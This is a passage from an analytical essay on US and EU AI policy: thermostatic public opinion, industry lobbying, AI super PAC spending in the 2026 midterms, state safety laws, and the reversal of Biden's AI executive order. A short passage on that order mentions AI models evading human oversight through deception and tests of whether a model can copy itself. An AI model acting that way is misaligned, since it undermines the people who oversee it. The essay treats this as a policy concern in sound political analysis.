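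American AI policy is divided among Congress, federal agencies, states and the counties that approve data centres. A strict state law could make residents less eager for a federal one, even though a single state may be unable to deal with the most dangerous systems. Members of Congress who read that most voters want more regulation cannot tell whether those voters want Congress, their state or their county to act. Federal preemption of state laws would make responsibility clearer, since voters would know to blame the federal government for weak rules. That would help democratic control, but preemption would also displace state laws already in force.

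State governments respond to public opinion, but unevenly. Caughey and Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* uses data from 1936 to 2014 to show that the more liberal a state's public was, the more its policies tended to shift in a liberal direction later. But *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (2013) finds that spending on education and welfare followed the state's own opinion only where the legislature was highly professional. Elsewhere, legislators responded to national opinion. States whose lawmakers have little staff or time may therefore follow national opinion on AI even when their own residents want something different.

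Dividing power within the national government may help policy follow public opinion. Soroka and Wlezien found that American policy followed opinion on more subjects than British policy did, although the British public reacted more sharply to spending. A British cabinet usually controls Parliament between elections, whereas Congress can correct a president who moves too far from public opinion. This is encouraging for AI because much of the industry is American. But Congress makes these corrections by changing budgets and bills that it has to pass anyway, and it usually fails to pass any legislation on AI.

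### Do people react to policy or to the president?

The thermostatic model seems to require a public that notices changes in policy, yet many people pay little attention to politics. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, a 2021 book by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, offers a simpler explanation, called the *implied thermostat*. Americans know who the president is, and they know that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans want it to do less, so they can guess which way policy is moving.

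*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier draft by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, illustrates how support for more government can change while voters' policy preferences stay the same. In its example, policy runs from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning more government. Democratic policy is at 30 and Republican policy at 70. A third of voters want something below 30, a third something in between and a third something above 70. Under a Democratic president, only the first third asks for more government. Under a Republican, the middle third does too, so support for more government doubles from 33% to 67%.

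This works only if the parties regularly disagree. Atkinson and colleagues therefore separate partisan issues from nonpartisan issues and issues of cultural change. On nonpartisan issues, such as space exploration, people can infer little about policy from the president's party. On issues of cultural change, such as gay rights, opinion moves in one direction for decades as people change their minds and younger generations replace older ones.

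AI could belong to more than one of these groups. In the draft's tests, opinion on regulating business moved away from the president's party by an average of 0.4 points a year, while opinion on science and technology showed no such reaction. Views on AI do not yet divide neatly by party, so for now AI may behave more like science policy. If it came to resemble business regulation, demand for AI rules would tend to rise under Republican presidents and fall under Democratic ones. If a Democrat then won in 2028 on a promise to regulate AI, public support for regulation might fall somewhat before Congress passed anything, because voters would assume that regulation was already increasing. The reversal of US AI policy under a new president in 2025 could have taught voters to make that assumption.

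Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin accept part of this argument in *What moves (spending) mood?* (2025), which tested it on American opinion about education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. Net support for spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents, as the implied thermostat predicts. But adding the president's party to the equation reduced the estimated effect of social spending by only about an eighth. People seem to respond to both the president's party and government spending.

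In the same study, Van Hauwaert and colleagues examine why opinions on different subjects rise and fall together. About half of the movement in opinion on health, welfare, the environment and education was common to all four. When the economy grows, people want more spending on health, welfare and the environment. When total social spending rises, they want less for health and the environment, though the result for welfare is less clear. Opinion on education did not reliably follow economic growth or total social spending. The researchers did not study regulation, and it is unclear whether the pattern applies there. If it does, support for AI rules could fall because voters had come to think that government was doing too much in general, even if AI policy had not changed.

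### Do voters lead politicians or follow them?

A more serious objection is that politicians may shape the opinions they later respond to. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people hold conflicting ideas about an issue and answer surveys with whichever come to mind. Those ideas come largely from politicians, experts and the media. People who follow politics tend to adopt a view that leaders share, but they divide along party lines when leaders disagree. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels went further in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), arguing that most voters choose a party because of their social identity and then adopt many of its positions.

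If this is right, politicians can close the gap by changing what people want instead of changing policy. In the worked example, leaders who persuaded the public to want 40 instead of 60 would halve the gap without passing any rules. The public would appear more satisfied in polls, but AI companies would be no more constrained than before.

Defenders of the thermostatic model can reply that public opinion often moves away from the president's position. If people simply followed their leaders, they should move towards it, because a president has more opportunities to persuade the public than anyone else. Coggins and colleagues found movement away from the president on 20 of 21 partisan issues, although only about half of the individual results were statistically significant. Wlezien also reports in the interview that Democrats and Republicans adjust their preferences in nearly the same way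 when spending changes. If voters only repeated their own party's message, the two groups would be more likely to move apart.

The opposition may still influence public opinion. McGann and colleagues suggest that British opinion turns sharply against new policies partly because the opposition party campaigns against them. A thermostatic reaction could therefore depend on politicians telling voters that the government has gone too far or done too little. Leaders may also influence P*, the level people want in the long run, while the public still reacts to changes in P.

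People are probably more likely to follow leaders on AI questions they can't judge for themselves. On data centres, governors seem to have followed voters. But few voters have any experience of testing a frontier model or trying to shut one down, so on those questions they have to rely on experts, companies and politicians. Their views could change quickly if those groups agreed on a danger, or split by party if they did not.

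## Can industry money and lobbying outweigh voters?

Officials who want to follow public opinion on AI also hear from companies with a lot to lose. Companies can pay lobbyists to argue over the wording of a bill, and they or their executives can pay for advertisements that help or hurt candidates. Lobbying has probably weakened and delayed AI rules in the US and the EU. Campaign money achieved less in 2026, when the candidates AI donors preferred lost most of the close races the donors had spent money on.

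### Do ordinary voters have any influence?

The best-known evidence that voters have very little influence on policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people, at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change.

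When Gilens and Page looked at middle-income support alone, it predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64 (a higher number means that the chance of a policy change rose more steeply with support for it). When they also included affluent people and interest groups, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did.

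Critics answer that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, points to a correlation of 0.78 between the two groups' preferences in the same data. Statistical methods can separate the two groups' influence only where their preferences differ, so the result rests on a small share of the questions. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined those disagreements in their paper *When do the Rich Win?* According to a passage quoted in Washington Monthly (2016), the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time, and when they disagreed the rich won "only a little more often than the middle".

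In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens replies that getting what you want is different from having influence. Middle-income people may often get their way only because richer people happen to agree with them. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns accepts that this coincidental representation could be worrying but disputes its extent. In a more recent comment, which the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns argued that there is strong evidence that policy responds to the general public. He warned that people who believed otherwise would conclude that they could do nothing.

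Affluent and middle-income voters may agree on some AI questions and not on others. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high incomes put less weight on safety than others did, but the difference was one of degree. The two groups could easily agree that companies should test dangerous models. They might disagree about who should bear the cost if AI replaces workers, since affluent people own most of the shares that would gain value.

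The data also leave out much of politics. Pollsters ask about proposals the public might have heard of, and seldom about the definition of a "covered model" or the date a duty begins. Business may have its greatest influence over provisions like these.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed this idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied how countries including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, and the managers of large companies generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. They were less successful on executive pay, which made headlines and angered people.

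Culpepper argues that legislators rely on managers who already know the details of takeover law, because learning those details takes time and wins hardly any votes. Company representatives sit on the committees that draft the rules, and journalists go to the same people for an explanation. Culpepper calls this *quiet politics*, in which business wins because hardly anyone else is paying attention. If voters begin to care, a politician can gain by opposing the companies, and the managers' expertise counts for less.

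AI policy includes both kinds of issue. Voters are angry about data centres, but few could say when a company should have to report a safety incident. A single bill can also involve both kinds. Legislators can tell voters that they passed an AI safety law, while lobbyists concentrate on details such as which companies it covers.

The companies spend heavily on lobbying. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by NPR, which receives money from Anthropic, gives figures from Issue One. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, about $95,000 for each member. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending rose more than fourfold from a year earlier to $1.56 million, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $1.02 million. The larger companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the 2025 total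 overstates what they spent on AI rules.

### What happened to the first AI safety laws

Three state bills allow a rough test, because legislators rewrote each of them while AI companies were lobbying.

| Bill | What an earlier version contained | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | A new state agency for frontier models, perjury penalties for false safety statements, and lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm | Legislators dropped the agency and the perjury penalties and narrowed the power to sue before harm | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
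| California's SB 53 | Independent safety audits from 2030 | Legislators dropped the audits | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban away and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million | Hochul signed it in December 2025 |

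SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for several of the amendments and then cautiously supported the amended bill. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

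A year later he signed SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener had also written. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It does not require them to let outsiders check that their models are safe. The RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

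In each case, the dropped provisions were among those that would have constrained companies most. Culpepper's theory would predict this, since very few voters knew whether a bill included audits. But lobbying is not the only possible reason. Legislators amend most bills, some of the critics were academics with no money at stake, and Hochul had a reasonable argument for keeping New York's rules close to California's.

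The companies also failed to stop regulation altogether. No state had a law on the safety of frontier models when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but two of the largest states had one fifteen months later. The opposition delayed such rules by about a year and removed the strongest provisions. The delay matters in an industry growing this fast, but the lost provisions may matter more, because a published safety plan helps to prevent a loss of control only if somebody can find out whether the company follows it.

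By contrast, the EU postponed rules it had already passed. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff or banks use to judge borrowers. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay as part of a package called the *Digital Omnibus*.

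The amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU passed this delay in about eight months, after taking more than three years to pass the Act itself.

Companies had influence, but they also had a practical argument for delay, because the European bodies that write technical standards were late and firms didn't know exactly how to comply. Voters had also elected a more right-wing European Parliament in 2024, which may have made a delay easier to pass. The amendment postponed duties that few voters had heard of, but it also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, a change voters were likely to notice because anyone can understand the harm.

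### Two camps with AI money

In the US midterms, the AI industry campaigned much more publicly, through super PACs. A *super PAC* is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the model for the AI groups to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who favoured strict regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties.

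Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025 with a promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the US in AI (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

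Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. According to the Texas Tribune, some of its aims are to keep the states' power to regulate AI, protect whistleblowers, and make developers of advanced models tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections, but a gift for public education can free other money for campaigns. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and it passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed more than $2 million to another of the network's super PACs.

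Both networks ran separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, which let them send opposite messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a report for the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, its Republican arm called the candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

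The Texas Tribune found that most of the AI groups' advertisements there did not mention AI. The groups were trying to get the benefits of quiet politics in a public campaign. Gober's supporters heard that he was a fighter, but voters could not tell from the advertisement that they were also choosing between approaches to AI. Gober knew who had paid for nearly half the advertising on his behalf. He won his primary.

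Researchers disagree about what such spending achieves. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the groups mainly elect people who already agree with them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the spending also affects politicians who received none of it, because they know the industry will spend again and may fear angering it. If Vandewalker is right, a super PAC could influence Congress even when its candidates lose, as long as their opponents suffer enough to scare other politicians.

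### The Manhattan primary

Leading the Future tried to make an example of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat that Democrats almost always win. One early advertisement argued that laws like RAISE would create a chaotic patchwork of state rules. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other counts differ because they include other groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that $8 million was spent against Bores and that all the groups favouring regulation spent $19 million supporting him.

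Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race, but the district still chose someone who wanted strict AI rules. Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

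The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in crediting the attacks, and Public First's money also raised Bores's profile. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Bores's loss does not show that Public First's money failed.

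Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both sides were partly addressing other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to see that anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input would become a target, while Public First wanted them to see that they would have support. After the primary, other candidates could see that it was possible to oppose the industry and survive. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI bill the White House had helped to stop, attacked AI super PACs and technology "oligarchs" in his own campaign and won his primary on the same day. These cases do not rule out deterrence, because nobody can count the legislators who quietly decided not to propose a bill.

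### The general election

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, tracks the spending through federal filings. She counts $50.2 million of it as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. The Democratic figure probably includes the money spent against Bores, because that money helped the other Democrats in the primary. By Rogelberg's count, about a third of the $79 million went to that primary.

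After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. The networks may also have favoured primaries because in a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it, so spending can have more effect there.

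White reports that 72% of spending went to competitive races, but she includes competitive primaries and combines AI money with the much larger sums from cryptocurrency. Her figure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 5%.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, by Stan's count, some of it in her primary runoff. This was the most it spent on any competitive general election race. The industry's money gave her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, part of her argument. Andrews's advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living. Andrews won, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) described her victory as one of the most shocking Senate results of the night.

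The other figures below come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
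| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

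A Democrat won every race in the table. Leading the Future backed the Republican in South Carolina and lost, as did Public First in Alabama. Public First won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican. A candidate's party predicts these results better than the candidate's position on AI does.

### How to count a win

Super PACs can make their success rate look better by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win, which White calls a "back the winners" strategy. For the AI and cryptocurrency groups combined, races with such candidates made up 61% of the contests they entered but only 18% of their spending. The donors may also be buying goodwill from future members of Congress or rewarding past support.

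After the election, Fairshake's spokesman told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

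Leading the Future had described its aim in similar terms, as building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that measure, a new member from a safe seat counts as a success, even if they would have won anyway, and some of these members will vote on AI bills. Public First instead stressed the defeats and called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

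White's totals also need care because they combine AI and cryptocurrency money. On the morning after the election, she reported that the two industries' groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then and had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won. The AI losses were much smaller. In Kansas, for instance, an AI group spent $81,000 on a Senate candidate who lost, which is too little to show whether such advertising works.

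### Did voters beat the money?

Voters chose many candidates whom the AI industry had opposed, but not necessarily because of AI. They ranked the economy and the state of democracy far above AI among their concerns. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that Democrats did a little over four points better than public information had suggested. A national swing of that size can defeat a senator whatever AI donors do. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about costs and corruption, and that data centres fitted both complaints because their builders received tax breaks while electricity bills rose.

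Newsweek offers more direct evidence. It had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. But the comparison also depends on how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. If most were, the figure shows that Republicans lost, but not that being a booster hurt them.

Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, well over the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all their races. Parties test their messages before paying for them, so Democratic strategists evidently thought this one would win votes. Voters who opposed the industry therefore had money on their side too, because a party has its own reasons to fund such opposition once it is popular enough.

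Congressional Republicans also reacted before the election, proposing a Ratepayer Protection Act that would have stopped data-centre operators from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households and small businesses. The bill failed, and its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, lost to Brown. But even Husted, whom Newsweek classed as an AI booster, had concluded that he needed to do something about electricity bills.

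All this fits Culpepper's theory fairly well. The industry did worst on data centres, the AI issue that voters knew most about. There was no comparable public fight over testing frontier models. In New York's 12th District, where the safety of those models was an issue, one part of the AI industry paid to attack Bores and another paid to defend him.

That split makes it harder to say what would count as a victory for voters. Without Anthropic's backing, supporters of stricter rules would have had far less money. However, Anthropic may support rules that it can comply with more easily than its rivals can, and voters might want stricter ones. Critics of the company call this regulatory capture, which means shaping rules for one's own benefit. One point against that charge is that SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, largely spares small competitors because it puts its main duties on developers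 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two networks' positions are also closer than their advertisements suggest, since both accept some regulation and want to protect children online.

### What the winners promised

Lasher made the most specific commitments, because his primary focused on AI more than any other race did. He promised to protect children, jobs and the environment from AI companies, and he brings to Congress his support for the RAISE Act and a data-centre moratorium. Andrews and Brown campaigned mainly against what data centres cost ordinary people. Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Neither message committed them to a position on testing AI models. In Utah, Fiefia says he will continue his work on AI in the state senate.

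Hardly any of the winners have had a chance to keep these promises, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. New members have little control over which bills reach a vote, and Roberts expects the effect of the AI money to depend on which party holds the majority and which committees the new members join. Much of the work will then move to drafting bills, when legislators decide which companies a law covers, who checks their safety claims and how large the fines are. Lobbyists will be present throughout the drafting, which most voters will not follow. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, which it could spend in the 2028 primaries against members who write a bill it dislikes.

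## What happens to AI policy when a government changes?

How quickly a new government can cancel an AI policy, if it can at all, depends mostly on the policy's legal form. President Joe Biden set much of US policy on advanced AI by executive order, an instruction to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked the main order on the day he took office in January 2025. Trump's administration took 22 months to formally repeal Biden's last big rule on chip exports, and it has so far failed to get Congress to override the states' AI laws.

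### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies.

Its strictest provisions applied to companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of the most powerful models. They had to report what they were training, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the duty initially covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training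 data were mainly biological. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The smallest clusters covered could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed.

The order also dealt with loss of control. Its definition of dangerous models included any that could evade human oversight through deception, and companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself. But the reporting duty did not let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model, whatever the reports contained.

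In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports routine. It had not finished it when Biden left office, so the duty to report still depended on the order.

### What Trump cancelled in his first week

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists 78 revocations on subjects as varied as Arctic drilling and ethics rules for officials. Trump did not have to give a reason specific to AI, consult anyone or wait.

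An executive order is this easy to cancel because a president is only telling the executive branch how to use powers it already has, and the next president can give different instructions. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a future president could bring back the reporting duty just as quickly, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and told agencies to review all the actions they had taken under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

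The plan came out on July 23, 2025. Skadden (2025), a law firm, summarised its approach as deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls, all meant to secure American dominance of AI. The plan still supported some safety research, calling for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

### What took months

The AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, tested models for dangerous abilities. No statute had created it or fixed its mission, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change its name and mission by announcement. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. It would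 also keep signing voluntary testing agreements with developers, and focus its testing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That seems largely right for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, and both kept working with the renamed centre. Either side could have ended the agreements, but they survived because the companies and the new administration both still wanted them. The emphasis on demonstrable risks could still lead to less research on loss of control, which nobody can fully demonstrate before it happens.

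Removing the chip rule was more complicated. A week before leaving office, Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the internal parameters of the most advanced models to much of the world. Exporters were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

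The rule still existed legally. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. The department accepted that the rule remained in the federal code. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they still faced some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

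The Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). By then the rule had gone unenforced for 18 months. A regulation is harder to undo than an executive order, but a government can stop enforcing a regulation it dislikes. AI safety rules that depended on federal inspectors would have the same weakness.

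### Why state laws survived

An executive order cannot overturn a state law. To remove the law, the administration has to persuade Congress to preempt it, win in court or put pressure on the state.

Republican leaders first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate tied its version to federal broadband money, but Republican governors, state officials and child safety campaigners objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Many of the 99 still wanted some form of preemption, but by then the moratorium had too little support to be worth defending. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

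Trump then signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out several ways to weaken them:

- The Justice Department would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on it would lose access to some broadband funds. Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
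- Two federal regulators would look for ways to override state rules on AI disclosure and on changes to what models tell users.
- Trump's advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempted conflicting state laws.

The draft law was to leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. Voters care far more about the first two than about testing frontier models, so the order left alone the state laws that would have been most unpopular to attack.

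None of this cancelled a state law directly, but it had effects. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* quotes the privacy lawyer David Stauss, who says the administration helped kill bills in Utah and Florida. Federal pressure seems to work better on bills than on enacted laws, because a bill dies if the legislature does nothing.

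The table compares how long different kinds of policy lasted after Trump took office.

| Legal form | Example | What it takes to undo | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Biden's Order 14110 | Another order | Revoked the same day |
| Agency mission | AI Safety Institute | A decision by the Commerce Secretary | New name and mission after four and a half months |
| Federal regulation | AI Diffusion Rule | A new regulation | Enforcement cancelled after four months, formal repeal after 22 |
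| State law | California's SB 53 | The state legislature, a court or Congress | Still in force |
| Federal statute | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | An act of Congress | Still in force |

The 2020 Act in the last row mainly organises federal AI research. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of that part of federal law, prints the Act in full, and its only mention of Order 14110 is a note below the text saying that the order was revoked. Trump's Order 14179 uses the Act's definition of AI. Congress had passed the Act as part of a defence bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and both chambers overrode the veto.

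Some invented numbers show how much the legal form can matter. Suppose that after each presidential election there is an even chance that the president wants to abolish a particular safeguard, and the same for each chamber of Congress. An executive order has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of surviving three elections. A statute disappears only if the president and both chambers all want to repeal it, so it has an 87.5% chance of surviving each election and a 67% chance of surviving three. In reality, a president's party often wins Congress too, which makes repeal more likely, while the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate make it less likely. The same obstacles also make a statute hard to pass. Biden could act within a year of ChatGPT's release because he did not need Congress, which still has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

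### Did voters ask for the reversal?

Trump promised voters in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's AI order. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, calling the order dangerous and a barrier to innovation. Anyone who wanted lighter AI rules could have voted for him on that basis.

Very few people seem to have based their vote on AI policy in the 2024 US presidential election. In the Associated Press's 2024 election survey, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy and jobs as the country's most important problem, and about 2 in 10 named immigration. AI came up only in passing when Trump debated Kamala Harris, mostly as a race with China. Trump revoked Biden's AI policy in an order that covered everything from border policy to diversity programmes, and he used the phrase "deeply unpopular" there to describe the previous administration's practices in general.

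Polls suggest that the public wanted something closer to the opposite. In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted faster development with fewer rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey at the end of that year, Americans also clearly preferred safety to innovation.

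These surveys asked about rules in general. Probably few of the respondents knew that a reporting duty for large models had existed, let alone that it was gone, and some of those who wanted safety rules might have found Biden's version clumsy. So the polls can't show that most people wanted Order 14110 back. But the revocation followed an election in which people voted on other things, and the polls make it hard to read it as a response to public demand.

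Voters who care mainly about prices can loosen or tighten AI rules without meaning to. Each of the last three presidential elections changed the party in the White House. If the parties disagree about a safeguard that exists only as an executive order, it may disappear and return every four years. A gap in research funding can be made up later, but a safeguard against losing control of AI would fail in its purpose if control were lost even once while it was suspended. Companies that expect a rule to vanish also have less reason to hire people and build systems to comply with it.

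Easy reversal also has advantages. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a guess about where danger might begin, and a government should be able to correct a bad guess quickly. Elections can correct such rules well when enough voters know which way they want the rules to move and hold someone responsible for moving them, but this was not true of AI in 2024.

### Trump's partial return to oversight

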